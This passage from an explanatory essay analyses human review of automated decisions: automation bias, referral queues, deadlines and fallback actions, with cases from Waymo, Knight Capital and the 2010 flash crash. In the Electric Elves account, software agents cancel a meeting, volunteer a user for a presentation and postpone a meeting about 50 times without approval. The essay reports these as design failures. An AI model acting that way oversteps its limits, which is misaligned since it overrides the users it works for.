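A hypothetical expert is right on 98% of easy cases and 83% of hard ones. If 80% of all cases are easy, the expert's average accuracy is 95%. The program is right on 80% of the hard cases, and the system refers only those to the expert. If each error costs 1,000 and each referral has a fee of 50, referral saves money only when the expert is more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the program. An organisation that relies on the expert's average would expect a 15-point lead and pay for referrals. The expert's lead on hard cases is only 3 points, so a referred case costs 220 on average, including the fee, compared with 200 for an automated decision.

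Changes in the referral rate can mislead in the same way. If this system also starts referring an equal number of easy cases, the arbiter's accuracy rises from 83% to 90.5%. A manager might credit experience or better tools, although the arbiter hasn't improved.

How much an expert's accuracy falls on referred cases depends largely on whether the expert has information that the program lacks. In the larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, participants without AI were right on 61.8% of the questions that the AI got wrong with low confidence, almost exactly their overall accuracy. The researchers had arranged this by giving participants three useful facts about each student that the AI didn't have, including weekly study hours. Even so, participants were right on only 29.8% of the questions that the AI got wrong with high confidence. In *Beyond AI advice*, tiebreakers did considerably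 worse on disputes in which the AI was wrong.

A doctor who can examine the patient or phone the family is a more promising arbiter than one who can only look at the same image again. Before relying on either doctor, the hospital could check how often they are right on past cases that the system would have referred.

### What regular reliance on automation does to a reviewer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and stop looking for evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to act on a false alarm, or to miss a danger because the system raised no alarm. It can arise because the reviewer anchors on a displayed answer, or because months of correct answers have built up trust in the system.

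People who leave a process to automation also lose *situation awareness*, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An arbiter who hasn't followed a case has to catch up before deciding. If that takes 20 seconds in the reactor example, the median rises from 32 to 52 seconds, and the chance of missing the 79-second deadline increases from 0.3% to 10%. Timing experts who already know the facts could therefore badly underestimate the arbiter time.

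The third problem is skill loss. Experts stay good at a task partly by doing it, and a two-stage system takes most ordinary cases away from them. Arbiters may eventually lose their sense of what is normal, which they need to spot abnormal cases. The lay experiments above are far too short to test this.

Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer, may have to ask permission before they delete files or send data to someone else. The many people who answer these requests are arbiters in the sense used here, because the action waits for their answer. But the type of action often triggers the request, whether or not the agent is uncertain, so the reviewer may see a long run of harmless requests.

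Suppose one request in 200 is harmful. One person approves everything unread, while a careful reviewer catches 90% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Approves everything | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Approval rate | 100% | 98.6% |
| Harmful requests caught | 0% | 90% |

The person who reads nothing makes more right decisions than the careful reviewer. The careful reviewer also approves nearly everything, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. The last row is the one that matters, and it can't be worked out from ordinary records unless someone finds out which approved actions did harm.

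One way to measure a reviewer's accuracy is to plant requests that look harmful but can't do any damage. If the reviewer catches all 29 planted requests, we can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of such requests. The catch rate also helps to decide whether the review is worth paying for. If each review costs 1 unit and 1 in 200 requests is harmful, a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests is worth the money when a harmful action costs more than about 222 units, ignoring the cost of mistaken refusals. If attention slips and the reviewer catches only 30%, that threshold rises to about 667 units.

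An arbiter probably pays less attention to the hundredth harmless request than to the first. The lay experiments can't show how much less, because their AIs answered at least a fifth of questions wrong, which is often enough to keep people alert.

### Restoring the arbiter's value

Supporters of human review can object that most of these problems come from how organisations use their experts. An expert who sees the evidence in a sensible order, knows why the case is in dispute and gets regular training might do much better than a hurried participant in an online study.

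When Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI's confidence was low and gave them more time for that reason, the participants' accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points in the low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong. This recovered roughly a quarter of the accuracy lost by showing them the wrong answer. Hiding the AI's answer until the arbiter has made a first judgment would avoid all of this loss in that judgment.

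Whether arbiters should answer before or after seeing the AI's answer may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two halves by how much they over-relied on the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant half scored 55% when they saw the AI's answer first and 70% when they had to answer first. The less reliant half did about equally well either way, but were faster when they saw the AI's answer first. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes also predicted their behaviour in the next ten, while personality questionnaires were of little use. An organisation could therefore test its arbiters and choose the order for each one. However, the researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and haven't tested such a policy.

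Feedback seems to reduce the AI's influence on people's confidence. When Li and colleagues told participants after each question whether they had been right, participants' confidence moved less towards the AI's and showed no significant lasting shift once the AI was gone. But many arbiters learn late or never whether they were right. A radiologist who clears a patient, for example, may not hear about a missed tumour for a year.

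The case for training is more theoretical. Rastogi, Swaroop, Fogliato, Li and their colleagues didn't compare trained arbiters with untrained ones. In the HCR model, turning a written procedure into a practised routine cuts the chance of missing the 79-second deadline from 6% to 0.3%. But an organisation can only train people for situations it has foreseen, and an arbiter's hardest cases may be the ones nobody foresaw.

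An organisation could also mix ordinary cases, and old ones with known answers, into the arbiter's work. These would provide practice and quick feedback, and would show how accurate the arbiter is on each kind of case. However, if they fill a tenth of the working day, the arbiter has a tenth less time for real referrals.

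## Waiting times when one arbiter serves many cases

An arbiter who needs five minutes per case can still take an hour to answer if other cases are ahead in the queue. The arbiter's response time therefore depends on how many cases the system refers.

Let $\mu$ be the *service rate*, the number of cases that the arbiter could decide in an hour of uninterrupted work, and $\lambda$ the number of cases referred per hour. If referrals arrive at random, the mean time from referral to decision is

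$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

An arbiter who takes five minutes per case on average has a service rate of 12.

| Referrals per hour | Share of time the arbiter is busy | Mean arbiter time | Cases that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 12 | 100% | No limit | Nearly all, eventually |

If an arbiter can decide 12 cases an hour and receives 12 an hour, the queue still grows without limit. Cases arrive at random, so the arbiter is sometimes idle and can't use that time on cases that haven't arrived yet.

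*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model for a radiologist reading scans. With $\rho = \lambda/\mu$, the probability that $n$ cases are waiting or under review is $\rho^n(1-\rho)$, which gives an average of $\rho/(1-\rho)$ cases. By *Little's law*, this average equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each case spends in the system, so dividing it by $\lambda$ gives the formula above. At 9 referrals an hour, for example, the arbiter has three cases on average, so the mean time per case is 3/9 of an hour, or 20 minutes.

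The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Referrals arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones) and don't depend on the length of the queue.
- One arbiter takes the cases in order of arrival, and no case leaves before its decision.
- The system has run long enough for the averages to settle.

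If every review took exactly five minutes, each referral would take an average of 12.5 minutes at 9 referrals an hour, not 20. When two arbiters share a queue of 18 referrals an hour, each referral takes an average of 11.4 minutes, compared with 20 when they have separate queues of 9. In all these cases, the wait rises steeply as the arbiters approach full capacity.

### When a stricter threshold does more harm

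Suppose a system handles 60 cases an hour. The program's confidence is 70% on six of them, 87% on three, 90% on two and 99% on the other 49, and these figures are well calibrated. The arbiter is right on 95% of referred cases. As in the earlier example, harm occurs in a waiting case at a rate of 0.3% a minute.

| Confidence threshold | Referrals per hour | Mean arbiter time | Harmed while waiting | Bad outcomes per 100 hours |
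|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | | | 288 |
| 80% | 6 | 10 minutes | 2.9% | 155 |
| 88% | 9 | 20 minutes | 5.7% | 162 |
| 95% | 11 | 60 minutes | 15.3% | 263 |

The strictest threshold loses most of the benefit of having an arbiter. The step from 80% to 88% increases total harm, even though the three extra cases gain from referral. Their risk of a bad outcome falls from 13% to 10.4%, and the break-even waiting time for a single case would allow their referral. But the six cases already in the queue now wait longer, which raises their risk from 7.8% to 10.4%.

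A rule that looks at one case at a time misses this effect. If the system raises its referral rate slightly, each additional case waits $1/(\mu-\lambda)$ hours itself and adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{(\mu-\lambda)^2}$$

hours to the waits of others. At 6 referrals an hour, that is 10 minutes for the case itself and 10 for everyone else combined. At 9 it is 20 minutes and an hour, and at 11 it is one hour and 11 hours. A busy arbiter's real fee therefore includes much more than the price of their time.

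### Moving urgent cases forward

An arbiter can also take the most urgent case first. Suppose 3 of the 9 hourly referrals are urgent, and the arbiter always finishes the current case before starting another. Without priorities, every case waits 15 minutes on average before its review begins. Taking urgent cases first cuts their average wait to 5 minutes and raises the average for the others to 20. The average over all nine is still 15, so prioritizing urgent cases reduces total harm only if each minute of delay harms them more than the others.

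Waiting times also depend on which cases get priority. If software flags six cases as urgent, three of them wrongly, the flagged cases wait 7.5 minutes and the three unflagged cases wait 30.

Radiology departments already use software of this kind to flag scans that may show a stroke, for example, and move them up the reading list. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the software changes only the order. Thompson and colleagues, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calculated that the software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments.

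In their example, one patient in ten has the disease, the software catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 11% of the others, and a single radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan. If the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, the average wait is only about 4 minutes, so the software can save little time. At 80%, the average wait is 40 minutes. If the radiologist interrupts other work for flagged scans at that workload, the same queueing model gives average waits of about 2 minutes for flagged scans and 49 for the rest. The software misses one sick patient in 20, and these patients wait nine minutes longer on average than they would without it.

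AI triage can also lengthen the wait for patients with a different urgent condition. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, also at the FDA, simulated a radiologist who reads scans for a blocked large artery in the brain and for bleeding between the brain and the skull. The software looked only for the blocked artery. At 80% load, patients with a blocked artery saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without one. At that setting, patients with bleeding waited up to 15 minutes longer on average. When the software flagged more scans, patients with a blocked artery saved less time, and the extra wait for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.

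A department could add software for the second condition. Mastrianni and colleagues compared putting all flagged scans in one fast queue with ranking them by condition. Ranking generally saved more time for the top condition but lengthened the wait for other time-sensitive ones. Their calculations and simulations assumed a single radiologist in order to estimate the largest likely gains and delays.

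### Referral rules that count the arbiter's capacity

Limiting the number of cases per expert is one simple way to control the queue. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applies such limits to fraud alerts at a financial firm. One model estimates whether an alert is fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. An optimiser then assigns a whole set of alerts at once, within each analyst's limit.

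Assigning cases together matters because the best expert for one case may be needed more elsewhere. Suppose Ann and Ben each have room for one case. Ann has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and a 94% chance on the second, while Ben has a 90% chance on the first and a 60% chance on the second. If the system gives Ann the first case because she is more likely than Ben to get it right, Ben gets the second, and they make 0.45 errors on average. Swapping the cases reduces the average to 0.16.

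The method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts. The limits can change from shift to shift without retraining, whereas a fixed fee per referral can't adjust to who is at work. Alves and colleagues also argue against training the program and the referral rule together, because the program could then perform worst on the cases it would normally refer, which is dangerous if the experts are away. However, the limits apply only to the number of cases, and the method doesn't penalize waiting.

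Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue itself. In each round, a language model answers a query with some level of confidence, $j$. The system either returns the answer or sends the query to an expert queue with limited room. A wrong answer costs $c_e$, a review costs $c_{exp}$, and every query in the queue costs $c_{hold}$ per round. With $b$ queries already in the queue, the best policy refers the new one when

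$$c_e(1-h_j) > M_t(b)$$

Here $h_j$ is the model's accuracy at that confidence level, and $M_t(b)$ is the review fee plus the expected increase in all future costs from making the queue one query longer. This is the earlier cost rule with the delay to everyone else added to the fee. The system refers a query to the arbiter when the model's accuracy is below $1 - M_t(b)/c_e$, and this threshold falls as the queue grows.

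In the main experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the expert finishes a query in 35% of rounds. For the last round, the formula then gives a threshold of 69% if the queue is empty, 35% if it holds four queries and 9% if it holds seven. In earlier rounds the threshold is no higher, because a new query can also delay later ones.

$h_j$ is unknown at first, and the system estimates it from the expert's answers, which it gets only for referred queries. If it starts accepting the model's answers at some confidence level too early, it stops referring those queries and gets no more expert answers that could correct the mistake. The proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by assuming that the model's accuracy is at the low end of what the evidence allows. In repeated runs on one set of mathematics problems, a variant that used plain averages had an excess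 cost of 11 to 10,658 over the best possible policy.

Saketos and colleagues tested the value of managing the queue on 50,000 medical exam questions, with an expert who finished a query in only 20% of rounds. A refined version of KL-PBD had an excess cost of 36. The same rule had an excess cost of 8,605, or about 0.17 per question, when it ignored the queue unless it was full. The two rules they tested that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds, and the system then had to accept the model's answer, however doubtful. When the expert finished every query immediately, both versions of the rule had the same excess cost, 41.9, so the whole advantage came from managing the queue.

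The simulated experts in these experiments are always right and never get tired. The gain also depends on the chosen penalty for waiting, which a hospital would have to estimate.

### Tired arbiters

A long queue may also make the arbiter less accurate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, which means false alarms rose from about 17 to about 28 per 100 healthy women. In a two-stage system, a drop in specificity this large could turn a worthwhile referral into a harmful one.

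Mou and colleagues base the referral rule on the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. The program keeps more cases when that record worsens, and can refer more again if the expert recovers after a break. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this rule was consistently more accurate than one that treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. The experts were simulated, although for the photographs their accuracy varied in the same way as that of real annotators.

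The method needs prompt feedback on the arbiter's answers, which is often unavailable in medicine. Mou and colleagues also describe an approach that ties accuracy to the number of cases the expert has handled. A hospital could count cases without waiting for diagnoses, but it would first need to know how quickly its radiologists tire.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the street.

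Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

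Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote workers who answer questions from the car, which may reject their advice, so they aren't quite arbiters. But a car that stops until it hears from them is still waiting in their queue. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles. That may be plenty when cars ask at unrelated times. If 1,000 cars asked at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people would need about seven minutes to reach the last one. A fast connection wouldn't help much. Waymo gives a median one-way network delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds, which doesn't measure how long a request waits for a free person.

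The queueing formula fails here because the requests had a common cause. If the arbiter who can decide 12 cases an hour and normally gets 6 receives 30 in one hour, about 18 are left at the end of it. A case arriving at that point waits about an hour and a half, and the backlog takes three hours to clear if arrivals return to normal. The average load over the month would hardly change.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summarised a March 2026 hearing on the outage. More than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

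How much of this the backlog caused is unclear. Waymo provided the explanation, and reports such as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quote the same statement. Gridlock would have trapped some cars anyway. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or how long stalled cars had blocked traffic. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions, including Waymo, revealed how often remote staff step in.

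Waymo's main remedy was to reduce referrals. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the December outage, it began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. A single update can then replace many separate confirmation requests. The company also told the hearing that it had created a "triage-type" system to prioritise operational problems, but it wouldn't say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

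Reducing referrals during a surge is also risky. Saketos and colleagues' policy does this automatically as the queue grows, but it assumes that the model stays equally accurate at each confidence level during the surge. An event that makes thousands of cases doubtful at once may also be of a kind the model has rarely handled, so its confidence would be least reliable just when the system relies on it more.

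## What the system does until the arbiter answers

Every referral needs a deadline for the arbiter's answer and a fallback action that the system takes if the deadline passes. Otherwise, a case stays open for as long as the arbiter is busy, asleep or out of contact, even if the delay causes harm.

The deadline has to leave enough time for the fallback action to work. If a car needs three seconds to brake to a stop and would hit an obstacle in eight, it can wait at most five seconds for an answer. Designers also have to decide how to handle late answers. An arbiter can still release a blocked payment but can't undo an emergency stop.

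### Passing a decision back and forth

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are plans for passing a decision between a program and a person. They write each strategy as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the program (the "agent"), and a number in brackets limits the wait. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and decides by itself if no answer comes. D stands for a change of schedule that allows more time but has a drawback, such as postponing the meeting in question.

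Their model compares strategies by expected utility, using these quantities:

- $Q_H(t)$ and $Q_A(t)$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decision at time $t$. Quality reflects both the chance of a right decision and the cost of a wrong one.
- $f(t)$ is the probability density of the human answering at time $t$, and $F(t)$ is the probability of an answer by then.
- $W(t)$ is the cost of leaving the matter undecided until time $t$.
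- $D_{cost}$ is the price of a schedule change, and $D_{value}$ is the amount of time it takes off the clock.

If the agent asks the human and takes the decision back at time $T$, the expected utility is

$$EU = \int_0^T f(t)\,\big[Q_H(t) - W(t)\big]\,dt + \big[1-F(T)\big]\big[Q_A(T) - W(T)\big]$$

The integral covers every moment at which the human might answer. The other term covers the case where no answer comes by $T$ and the agent then decides.

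Suppose the human's decision is worth 100 and the agent's is worth 60. The human takes five minutes to answer on average, and the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. Waiting $t$ minutes subtracts $t^2$ from the decision's value, so the loss is 1 after one minute and 100 after ten.

| Time limit | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 60 |
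| 2 minutes | 70.1 |
| 4 minutes | 72.5 |
| 10 minutes | 64.9 |
| No limit | 50 |

Asking with no time limit is worse here than not asking. The best limit is four minutes. The human answers at a rate of 0.2 per minute and is 40 points better than the agent, so waiting gains an expected 8 points a minute. After $t$ minutes, waiting also loses $2t$ points a minute, which reaches 8 at four minutes, so waiting any longer loses more than it gains.

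If the cost instead rose steadily by 5 points a minute, waiting would always be worthwhile and the agent should never take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues derive this result more generally for a constant chance of an answer and costs that don't accelerate. A time limit therefore needs a justification, such as an accelerating cost of delay or a long silence that suggests the arbiter never saw the request.

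In the same example, suppose the human hasn't answered after four minutes and the agent can take a D action that postpones the meeting by four minutes and restarts the clock for waiting costs. Leaving aside the cost already incurred, deciding now is worth 60 and waiting for the human again is worth 72.5, so postponing is worthwhile if it costs less than 12.5. If it costs 5, including this option raises the expected utility of the whole strategy from 72.5 to 75.8. However, if the cost stays at 5, it is also worthwhile to postpone again after every further four minutes of silence.

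Gaining time is most useful when the human is moderately likely to answer, because someone who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and someone who can't be reached won't use it.

### An office that tried it

Scerri and colleagues developed this model after simpler rules had failed in their own office at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each researcher a software agent that told colleagues whether its user would make it to a meeting. The agent could also postpone or cancel the meeting, volunteer its user for a presentation, and order lunch.

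In the first version, the agents learned from their users' choices when to decide alone and when to ask. An agent that asked would wait indefinitely for an answer, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided. This helped, but one agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

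Neither the first version, which had no time limit, nor the second, which had a fixed one, adapted to the situation. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks, but about an hour on a handheld device. In the worked example, a five-minute limit is worth 72.1 if the human takes five minutes on average to answer and 39.5 if the average is an hour, compared with 60 for deciding at once. The best limit also depends on how bad the agent's own decision might be. If that decision were worth 10 rather than 60, the agent should wait nine minutes instead of four for a human at a desk.

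The researchers replaced the learned rules with a *Markov decision process*, a planning method that accounts for what might happen after each action and chooses the action with the best expected result. The process used the user's location, the time until the meeting, and the number of earlier postponements. It gave a mistaken cancellation a large penalty, so the agent would ask before cancelling an important meeting. It also effectively ruled out a fourth postponement.

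Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. The catastrophic mistakes did not recur after the switch to the new method. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. Some users started arriving a minute or two early so that their agents wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

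This is encouraging, but the designers were among the users, and there was no comparison group. The before-and-after comparison also can't show how much of the benefit came from repeated transfers and how much from counting the cost of mistakes. Scerri and colleagues' simulations provide some separate support for repeated transfers. With randomly chosen costs, response times and decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

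A fixed time limit can work well if response times and stakes hardly change from case to case. The agents' auctions to choose presenters, for example, ran under much the same conditions each time. Three lines of code that asked the human and then let the agent decide would have closed three past auctions within a few hours of the times set by the full planner.

### Warning a person or acting at once

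When only seconds remain, a system may have time to warn a person but not to ask a question. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) consider a driver who does nothing when the car in front brakes hard. They compare having the computer sound a warning with having it apply the brakes.

Let $d$ be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, $n$ the probability that it recognises the driver's inaction, and $a$ the probability that a warned driver brakes in time. If the two kinds of recognition fail independently, and the brakes and the warning device work, the chances of preventing an accident are

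$$P_{\text{warning}} = d\,n\,a \qquad\qquad P_{\text{action}} = d\,n$$

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.70, a warning prevents 65% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%. Automatic braking prevents more because it doesn't need the driver to respond.

The disadvantage of action is the harm it does when the computer is wrong. Mistaken warnings and mistaken braking are equally likely in the model, since both happen when the computer sees danger in a safe situation. A driver can look up, see that the road is clear and ignore a warning. Automatic braking removes this human check between the computer's error and its effect, and a car behind may hit the suddenly braking car before anyone can correct the mistake. (Mistaken warnings aren't harmless either, since drivers who get too many may stop trusting the real ones.)

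Suppose that ten of every 100,000 moments when a driver isn't braking are dangerous, and that the computer wrongly detects danger in 0.1% of the others. Automatic braking then prevents 2.8 more accidents than a warning would, and the two systems each intervene by mistake about 98 times. Braking is the better choice if the extra harm from mistaken braking, compared with a mistaken warning, is less than about 1/35 of the harm from an accident. If the computer made ten times as many mistakes, that limit would fall to about 1/350.

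The computer could make fewer mistakes by collecting information for longer, but a later warning is less effective because the driver has less time to react. The computer can delay automatic braking until the last moment at which it would still work.

Inagaki and Sheridan also describe driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about a system that prevented an unsafe lane change. They conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. One compromise is to make the steering wheel harder to turn while still letting a determined driver override the system. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so the results don't show how drivers would react after their car braked for no reason.

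A car could also warn the driver first and brake if the driver doesn't respond, which is the H(5)A strategy with a much shorter time limit. This gives the driver a chance to act without making safety depend on the driver's response. But the computer can't distinguish a driver who correctly ignores a false warning from one who has missed a real one, so the driver also needs a way to cancel the braking.

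### Types of fallback action

Fallback actions differ in how much they change the situation and how easily someone can undo them.

| Fallback action | Example | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A bank delays a suspicious payment | Waiting does little harm |
| Slow down | A delivery robot reduces speed near an unfamiliar object | Slower operation reduces the danger or buys time |
| Move to a safe state | A railway signal turns red | A safe state exists and the system can reach it in time |
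| Take a reversible step | Security software suspends an account | Someone can undo the step before it does much harm |
| Act and review afterwards | A car brakes and its maker studies the recording | Inaction is likely to do more harm than a mistaken action |

A system can combine these options, for example by slowing down while it waits and stopping if no answer arrives. If it acts before review, the review can improve future decisions and sometimes lead to compensation, but it can't prevent harm from the first error.

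### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then quickly recovered. The main US regulators of these markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The report describes an automatic pause in trading of one of the busiest contracts, the E-mini, which is a future on the S&P 500 share index.

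Many traders leave *stop-loss orders*, which tell an exchange to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a falling market, each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) checked whether the waiting orders would push the E-mini's price outside a range of six points in either direction, and briefly stopped trading if so.

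Trading in the E-mini paused at 2:45:28 p.m. and resumed five seconds later. No arbiter had to approve the pause or end it. According to the regulators' final report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes, selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini then rose. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, explained that traders had used the time to enter, change or cancel orders.

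The timing fits this explanation, but we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without the pause, and the exchange had an interest in presenting its software as a success. The market also took longer to recover fully than the price alone might suggest. According to FIA, a futures industry association, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near those prices remained much lower than before.

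The pause applied only to futures. CME Group pointed out that the stock market, which didn't have the same software, continued to fall steeply after the E-mini had stopped. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares when their prices moved sharply, but other exchanges that traded the same shares didn't have to. The CFTC and SEC recorded that some people thought orders had moved to those exchanges and made the falls worse, while others thought the slowdown had helped by attracting buyers. If a fallback action covers only one of several connected systems, its effect may depend on what the others do.

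Afterwards, the exchanges also cancelled trades in securities whose prices had fallen by 60% or more from their 2:40 p.m. level. Some shares had traded for as little as a penny.

A five-second pause may be too short for other problems. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might not be enough after a major news event, when traders would need time to work out what the news meant as well as to adjust their orders. US stock markets have much longer pauses, which stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13%. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed these market-wide circuit breakers, concluded that the halts in March 2020 appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm.

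### Knight Capital's missing stop

Knight Capital, a US broker, had a program that sent customers' share orders to the market. On 1 August 2012, it went wrong and kept sending orders for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When orders for a new trading service reached that server, they activated an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but a later change had disconnected the part that kept count, so it kept buying and selling. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades and ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without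 owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had people watching, but it had no effective automatic stop for this program. Senior staff saw large positions building up soon after the market opened. These positions were appearing in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop new orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so staff had to remember it, and the screen's figures lagged when trading was heavy.

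On average, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second. An automatic stop linked to the account's limit could therefore have halted trading almost immediately, before anyone knew what was wrong. Knight's technicians instead tried to find the fault while the program continued to trade. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old program too.

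The people at Knight were supervisors in the sense used earlier, because the program continued unless they intervened. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it from the market. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

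An automatic stop would have limited the loss while people investigated, though it wouldn't have prevented the faulty installation and could have interrupted legitimate trading on other days. A program that can make over a thousand trades a second needs a fallback that works before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

### Temporary isolation in computer security

A similar problem arises for security software when an employee's account starts downloading thousands of confidential files from an unfamiliar location. The employee may be travelling, or someone may have stolen the password. If an analyst needs half an hour to investigate, a thief could take everything in that time.

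The software can suspend the account and end its open sessions until the analyst decides. If the activity was legitimate, the analyst restores access. Deleting the account and wiping the employee's laptop might also stop the thief, but would make a mistake much harder to undo.

Reversibility lowers the confidence needed for action. With $L_F$ and $L_M$ again as the costs of a false alarm and a miss, an action that would stop the intrusion has the lower expected cost when the probability of an intrusion exceeds

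$$\frac{L_F}{L_F + L_M}$$

Suppose a missed intrusion costs 50,000, a needless half-hour suspension costs 200, and a needless deletion costs 20,000. The software should suspend the account if the probability of an intrusion is above 0.4%, but deletion is better than doing nothing only if that probability is above about 29%. The software can therefore suspend the account on weak evidence and leave the decision about deletion to the arbiter.

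Suspending an account can cause harm that restoring it won't undo. A nurse who can't open a patient's record for half an hour may give the wrong treatment. An attacker could also trigger suspensions to lock out the people who would respond to an attack. Organisations therefore need a separate route for emergency access and a limit on how many accounts the software can suspend without approval.

Temporary isolation also needs a deadline. If nobody reviews the suspension, an account meant to be locked for half an hour can stay locked for a week. Restoring access automatically would also be risky, because a thief could wait for it. The software could instead pass the case to another analyst when the first doesn't answer, or restore access to ordinary files while keeping the confidential ones closed.

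### When there is no safe state

All of these fallback actions are harder to design when the system can't safely stop. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to keep moving. Like a D action, circling near an airport can give the arbiter more time, but it uses fuel and doesn't help if another aircraft is seconds away. A safe option may also disappear, as when an aircraft on its takeoff run becomes too fast to stop on the remaining runway.

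Whether stopping is safe also depends on the surroundings. A driverless car may be safe if it stops on an empty side street, but it is in danger on a railway crossing. The Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut blocked emergency vehicles, so stopping could harm other people even while it protected the passengers. Handing control to a passenger also takes time, because the passenger must first understand the situation, so some rules set a minimum handover time.

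If there is no safe state, the system has to compare the dangers of the actions still available, including doing nothing. Suppose a collision-warning system estimates a 10% chance that two aircraft will collide if neither manoeuvres. A climb would prevent that collision, but would cause a new one in 1% of cases where there was no threat. Climbing carries a 0.9% risk of collision, compared with 10% for staying on course, so the system should recommend the climb even though it is 90% likely to be unnecessary.

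## How an automated stage trades time for confidence

Even without an arbiter, a system has to choose between acting on the evidence it has and taking more readings first. More readings usually make its answer more reliable, but the danger may grow while it takes them.

### Wald's sequential test

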